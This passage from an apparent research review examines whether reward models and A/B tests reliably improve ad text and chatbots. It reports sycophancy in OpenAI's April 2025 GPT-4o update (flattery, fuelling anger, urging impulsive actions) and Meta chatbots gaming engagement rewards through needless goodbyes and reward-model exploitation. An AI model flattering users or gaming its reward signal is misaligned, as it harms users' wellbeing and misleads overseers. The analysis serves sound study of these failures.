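During training, the predicted score kept rising, but the ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose which version of the generator to release by using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements. With these precautions, training with a reward model that was right on only about 57% of pairs still produced a generator that got more clicks. This trial provides better evidence than the email trials do that optimizing predicted scores can improve users' response, because the groups it compared differed mainly in whether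 the generator had been optimized in this way.

### Product titles at Alibaba

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, describe a system that writes product titles for ads on an Alibaba shopping platform. They considered click data too delayed and noisy to train a separate reward model. Instead they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator itself on pairs of texts. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but the score of a title y for a product x is

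score = β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the probability that the generator writes this title, π_ref is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. Training reduces the loss by making winning titles more likely and losing titles less likely than they were before training.

To collect pairs, the researchers generated five titles for each of 200,000 products and showed them alongside the human-written titles for two weeks, using 5% of the platform's traffic. They kept the generated titles with higher click rates than the human-written one, which gave 500,000 pairs. Nextdoor's fine-tuned generator learned to copy its baseline, but these pairs did not reward copying, because the human-written title lost in every one. They also left out products where the human-written title was better, so the generator could not learn from those.

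Most products had few views, so many of the winning titles probably won by chance. An earlier DPO model, trained on 50,000 pairs, had beaten the human title for only 42.1% of products. The researchers then trained models on products with different amounts of traffic and tested them on pairs from products with many views. The model trained on products with at most 100 views chose the better title 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the model trained on products with over 500 views.

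To reduce the noise, Chen and colleagues ran the data-collection test twice in parallel. Pairs in which the generated title won both tests got full weight in training, and other pairs got half. This filter is lenient, because if two titles are equally good, the one that won the first test by chance will win the second about half the time, so the pair still gets 75% of full weight on average. The final method also gave more weight to pairs with larger differences in click rate.

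The researchers then compared titles from five methods with human-written titles for a million new products. Each method used Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write one title per product.

| Method | Products where the generated title won | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating a strong title for a similar product | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the winning titles | 52.3% | +0.92% |
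| Standard DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.76% |

This is one of the few live comparisons that include prompting alone, and the pattern resembles Nextdoor's. A simple prompt did much worse than the human titles. Giving the generator a good title to imitate recovered about 9 points, and training on clicks added another 5, which put the generated titles ahead of the human ones. The imitation method involved more than prompting, because the researchers had trained the model to transfer styles and some of the titles it imitated came from ads with high click rates.

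The simple prompt also isn't a fair test of prompting, because a larger model with a carefully tested prompt might have closed more of the gap. No group had a reward model choose among five titles, so the trial, like Facebook's, can't show whether training does better than selection. The results have no error bars, so the smaller differences between methods are uncertain.

When Alibaba used the final method on all of its traffic, the click-through rate rose by 1.11% over human-written titles and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the gain in clicks was less than a quarter of the gain in the smaller test. The rise in revenue suggests that the extra clicks had some value to the business.

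Both Alibaba's system and Meta's email system learned from randomized tests. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* considers companies that have only ordinary records of what they published and how users responded. A news site might write more dramatic headlines during an election, when people read more news anyway. A generator trained on those records could mistakenly learn that dramatic headlines cause clicks. The paper proposes a way to correct for such outside influences during training.

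### Clickbait

Exaggeration can also increase opens and clicks. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that standard fine-tuning on A/B tests raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The fine-tuning also made the language more hyperbolic and narrowed the vocabulary. Sudhir (2026) used Upworthy's headline tests in a related presentation, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*.

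Best-of-N would have a much milder effect on the same generator. Even if a reward model always scored headlines containing "shocking" highest, choosing among five candidates would raise their share from 0.7% to 3.5% (1 − 0.993⁵). Reaching 43.7% would take about 82 candidates.

*From What Works to Why It Works* proposes a remedy: during fine-tuning, give the generator a list of tested explanations for why people engage with a text, such as curiosity about missing information or a focus on a protagonist. Lee's CV lists unfinished work on another remedy for marketing text, which requires the generator to stay consistent with the brand's usual voice. He reports that this consistency is a substitute for safety checks that require more resources, and that enforcing it improves the trade-off between engagement and safety.

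## Predicted scores and user response across chatbot releases

A chatbot company can use a reward model to assess a new chatbot before releasing it. The new chatbot and the current one answer the same prompts, the reward model scores every reply, and the company compares the averages. It then gives the new chatbot to a random group of users and measures how their behavior changes. After several releases, it can check whether chatbots with higher average scores also got a better response from users.

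The companies that have published records of predicted scores and user response across chatbot releases also train their chatbots with reward models. This training optimizes the score more strongly than picking one of a few candidates does.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues tested P[Love], their model of heart reactions, on ten past versions of Meta's chatbot, none of them trained on its scores. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts. The correlation between a version's average score and the change in its live rate of heart reactions was 0.95.

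This correlation is based on only ten versions, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so it is strong even at the low end. Han and colleagues redacted the individual values, so readers can't check whether one or two unusual versions account for much of the correlation. They also warn that slow signals such as retention are much harder to predict.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on P[Love]. During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one selected. Each version received at least a million live prompts.

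| Weight on P[Love] | Average P[Love] score | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The average predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, matching the direction and order of the live results. A million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts, so the 95% intervals for the live gains are wide, at 0.7% to 19% for the smaller and 19% to 37% for the larger. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts.

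Only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, so the drops in helpfulness that Han and colleagues report as 4% and 16% are not meaningful as percentages. If the drop were the same for every prompt, a drop of 0.25 would mean that the helpfulness model gives the original chatbot's reply about a 56% chance of being preferred. For the version with the lower weight, the chance is 52%. Safety violations also rose slightly, from 11.4% to almost 13% of replies to hostile prompts.

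The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye each time. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The needless goodbyes reflect the bias toward farewells in P[Love]'s training data, but they probably explain little of the 28% gain. If replies containing "bye" were still twice as likely as average to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. A warmer tone more likely explains most of the gain. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

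The live test measured heart reactions, and the paper doesn't report whether users came back more often. Heart reactions and retention were correlated in Meta's earlier data, but training can break that correlation if the chatbot learns to get hearts by ending conversations.

### Comparing chatbots and choosing replies

The correlation of 0.95 is good evidence that P[Love] can compare whole chatbots. It doesn't show that P[Love] can pick the best of several replies to one prompt, because averaging over 10,000 prompts removes most of the scoring error that makes that choice hard.

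Suppose a new chatbot's replies are better than the old one's by 0.1 standard deviations of true value, and the scoring error on a single reply has a standard deviation three times that of true value. Given two replies from the same chatbot, the reward model would pick the better one only 60% of the time. Over 10,000 prompts, the difference between the two chatbots' average scores would have a standard error of

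√(2 × (1 + 9)/10,000) ≈ 0.045

This is less than half the true gap, so the averages would put the chatbots in the right order about 99% of the time.

Two chatbots can also differ consistently in ways that replies from one chatbot do not. If one version is warmer than another, P[Love] can predict that it will get more hearts. But four candidate replies from the warmer version may be about equally warm, which leaves P[Love] with much less information for choosing among them.

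The training experiment provides some indirect evidence about using P[Love] to choose replies. Training repeatedly favored one of four replies to the same prompt, and hearts rose as P[Love] gained more influence over the choice. P[Love]'s choices must therefore have carried some information about users. But no users received P[Love]'s pick of four replies from an otherwise unchanged chatbot, so the benefit of selection alone is unknown.

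*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that an overall correlation can overstate how well a model chooses among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the dataset. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, after subtracting each prompt's average. Compared with choosing at random, picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have.

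Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, at 74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference scores. The overall correlation is the sum of a part that comes from differences between prompts and a part that comes from differences among answers to the same prompt. The second part is

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, which does not help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

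In the normal model, a correlation of 0.27 would achieve 27% of the possible gain. Ties probably explain the shortfall, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs. A trained reward model produces finer scores and should have fewer ties. Landesberg's four answers also came from several Llama setups, whereas best-of-N usually has one generator. In a pilot with a single generator, the overall correlation was 0.70, but selection achieved 2% of the possible gain. That figure is very uncertain because the pilot had 24 prompts. Neither experiment used live user behavior.

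### A score that reversed direction

A reward model that predicted user response well for past releases may do worse on later ones. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, examined a reward model that predicts whether a user of another Meta assistant will come back within six hours of a session. Every new version of the assistant answered the same 4,832 prompts, and the researchers compared the change in its average reward model score with the change in engagement over a seven-day A/B test. Some versions were new models, and others had only new instructions.

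The raw scores were unreliable when the two versions came from different capability tiers, Meta's rough classes of stronger and weaker models. In the earliest data, the reward model made 64 confident predictions about such pairs; 57 were right and 6 were in the wrong direction. But in the next batch of experiments, it predicted that engagement would rise in all 22 pairs, and engagement fell in every one.

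Li and colleagues had already built a combined score from the reward model's output and three other features known before the test, including whether the new model was in a higher or lower tier. The table shows how well both scores did on the next batch of 113 comparisons from eight experiments. Predictions that were neither right nor in the wrong direction were for versions with no clear effect on engagement.

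| Comparison | Score | Confident predictions | Right | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier (78) | Reward model alone | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| Same tier (78) | Combined | 42 | 25 | 0 |
| Different tiers (35) | Reward model alone | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| Different tiers (35) | Combined | 33 | 33 | 0 |

The combined score reached an F1 of 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the reward model alone. F1 averages precision and recall in a way that penalizes a low value of either. But the improvement across tiers seems to come mainly from the tier label. In the batch with 22 reversals, the label alone predicted the right direction every time, and adding the reward model's score didn't help. The combined score's success across tiers is therefore weak evidence that scoring the text predicts what users do.

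The reward model did better within a tier, where it never predicted the wrong direction of change and identified 23 of the 33 versions that clearly changed engagement. Adding the other features did not clearly improve the results. These comparisons are also closer to best-of-N, where one generator produces all the candidates, but they still use averages over thousands of prompts.

The 22 reversals are not all independent, because they came from only five experiments and many comparisons shared a control group. Still, they show how P[Love]'s correlation of 0.95 could fail to hold for an unusual new model. Before the reversals, the combined score had a correlation of 0.96 with engagement, on data that included experiments used to develop it. The reward model it included then failed across tiers.

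Meta uses the combined score to choose which training checkpoints and sets of instructions to test live. Li and colleagues still rely on A/B tests and human review for launch decisions.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* covers chatbots that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built fifteen versions and released the last eight to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. It compared each release with the chatbot already in use in a seven-day A/B test. Engagement breadth measures how regularly users engaged during the week, and engagement depth measures how much they engaged, counting only users who engaged at all.

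Seven of the eight releases improved engagement. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. If each release had been equally likely to help or harm engagement, the chance of at least seven helping would have been about 4%.

This record is stronger evidence for the development process as a whole than for the scores. Each version had passed offline checks before release, so the record doesn't show how users would have responded to low-scoring versions. Some releases also added features, such as letting users request images, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test. The main reward model was trained on trained annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging, so its success would be weak evidence about reward models trained on user behavior.

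Version 12 was the exception. On user traffic, the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for most successful versions, but among users breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. On internal traffic, which came from staff and contractors, the reward model preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the chatbot toward replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably.

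They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, and treat a rate above 65%, or a large gap between the win rates on the two kinds of traffic, as a warning. The next three versions stayed below 65% and improved engagement. But the rule is based on one failure in eight releases, so the exact threshold is little more than a guess. The gap might be the more useful warning, since a better chatbot should do well on both kinds of traffic.

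The ceiling doesn't apply to best-of-N. With two candidates and no change to the chatbot, best-of-N reaches a win rate of 67%, measured by the reward model's own scores.

Meta's main reward model also did poorly on each new batch of annotators' preferences until Meta retrained it. The table shows its accuracy on pairs from annotators who chatted with the bot live.

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
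|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October 2024 | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November 2024 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Each model's accuracy was close to chance on the batches it hadn't trained on, but the September model did no worse on pairs from December than on pairs from October. This suggests that each batch had its own peculiarities, such as replies from a new chatbot version or different annotators, because accuracy should have kept falling if annotators' tastes had drifted gradually. Accuracy dropped similarly for preferences between fixed replies to old conversations, but stayed somewhat above chance, at 55–62%.

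A reward model can look accurate on held-out pairs from its own period and still be nearly useless for ranking the next chatbot's replies. Recent data also mattered for training the chatbot itself, since one trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic had 10.6% more engagement depth than one trained on prompts from earlier versions.

In a small study, Meta's reward models for continued conversation and for thumbs-up ranked the chatbot versions largely as the main reward model did, and their scores tended to rise from version 7 to version 12. The scores apparently did not indicate that version 12 would fail.

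After that failure, the researchers decided not to train the chatbot directly on these two scores, citing biases such as the one toward farewells. They use the scores only to help rank candidate replies, and the best candidates become training examples.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28.

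According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favor agreeable replies.

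The A/B tests did not reveal the problem. They tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and usage, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested a handful of versions on users, and four employees said that users preferred the replies of the version it later released and were more likely to come back to it daily.

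Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' response, and it launched the update because of the latter.

The GPT-4o update failed differently from version 12 of Meta's character chatbots, which had a high predicted score but a worse response from users. The update got a better measured response, partly because it flattered users. A reward model that predicted user behavior more accurately could have helped Meta avoid version 12, but at OpenAI it might have favored the flattering model even more strongly.

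OpenAI has published no scores or A/B results for the update, so it is unclear how closely the two matched. It also did not report a test of the same update without the reward from user ratings, so it is uncertain how much that reward contributed to the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion internally, that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

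Many users complained as soon as everyone had the update. This doesn't necessarily contradict the A/B tests, because the people who post complaints may differ from the average user. The novelty may also have worn off. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But if the employees are right that daily return rates also improved, measuring return rates would not have been enough to catch the problem.

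OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, and that it is adding tests for flattery to its release process. Such tests matter because A/B testing can push a chatbot toward pleasing users. The blog post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares releasing only the updates that improve retention to a step of reinforcement learning. Choosing among a few versions by how users respond also resembles best-of-N, but uses real behavior instead of a predicted score. One such choice applies little pressure, but the pressure can accumulate if a company repeats it at every release, starting each time from the previous winner.

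More use may reflect benefit for some products but not others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and people who were already struggling may have used it more. Li and colleagues make a similar point about their six-hour signal, which can't show whether someone returned because the assistant helped or because it didn't.

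*SAGE* (2026) argues for using retention to choose among versions of a chatbot's instructions. It describes how Slingshot AI improves the instructions for Ash, a mental health chatbot, without training a reward model on user feedback. In each cycle, the company compares the current instructions with one to three alternatives that clinicians have reviewed. It rejects any that do worse on offline tests of safety and flattery, then chooses among the rest mainly by the share of users who return the next day.

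The argument for this measure is that companies can record it automatically, while many users don't complete questionnaires. People who engaged more with Ash also improved more on PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. But they may have kept using it because they were getting better. An association among users of one version also doesn't show that instructions chosen for higher retention relieve depression more.
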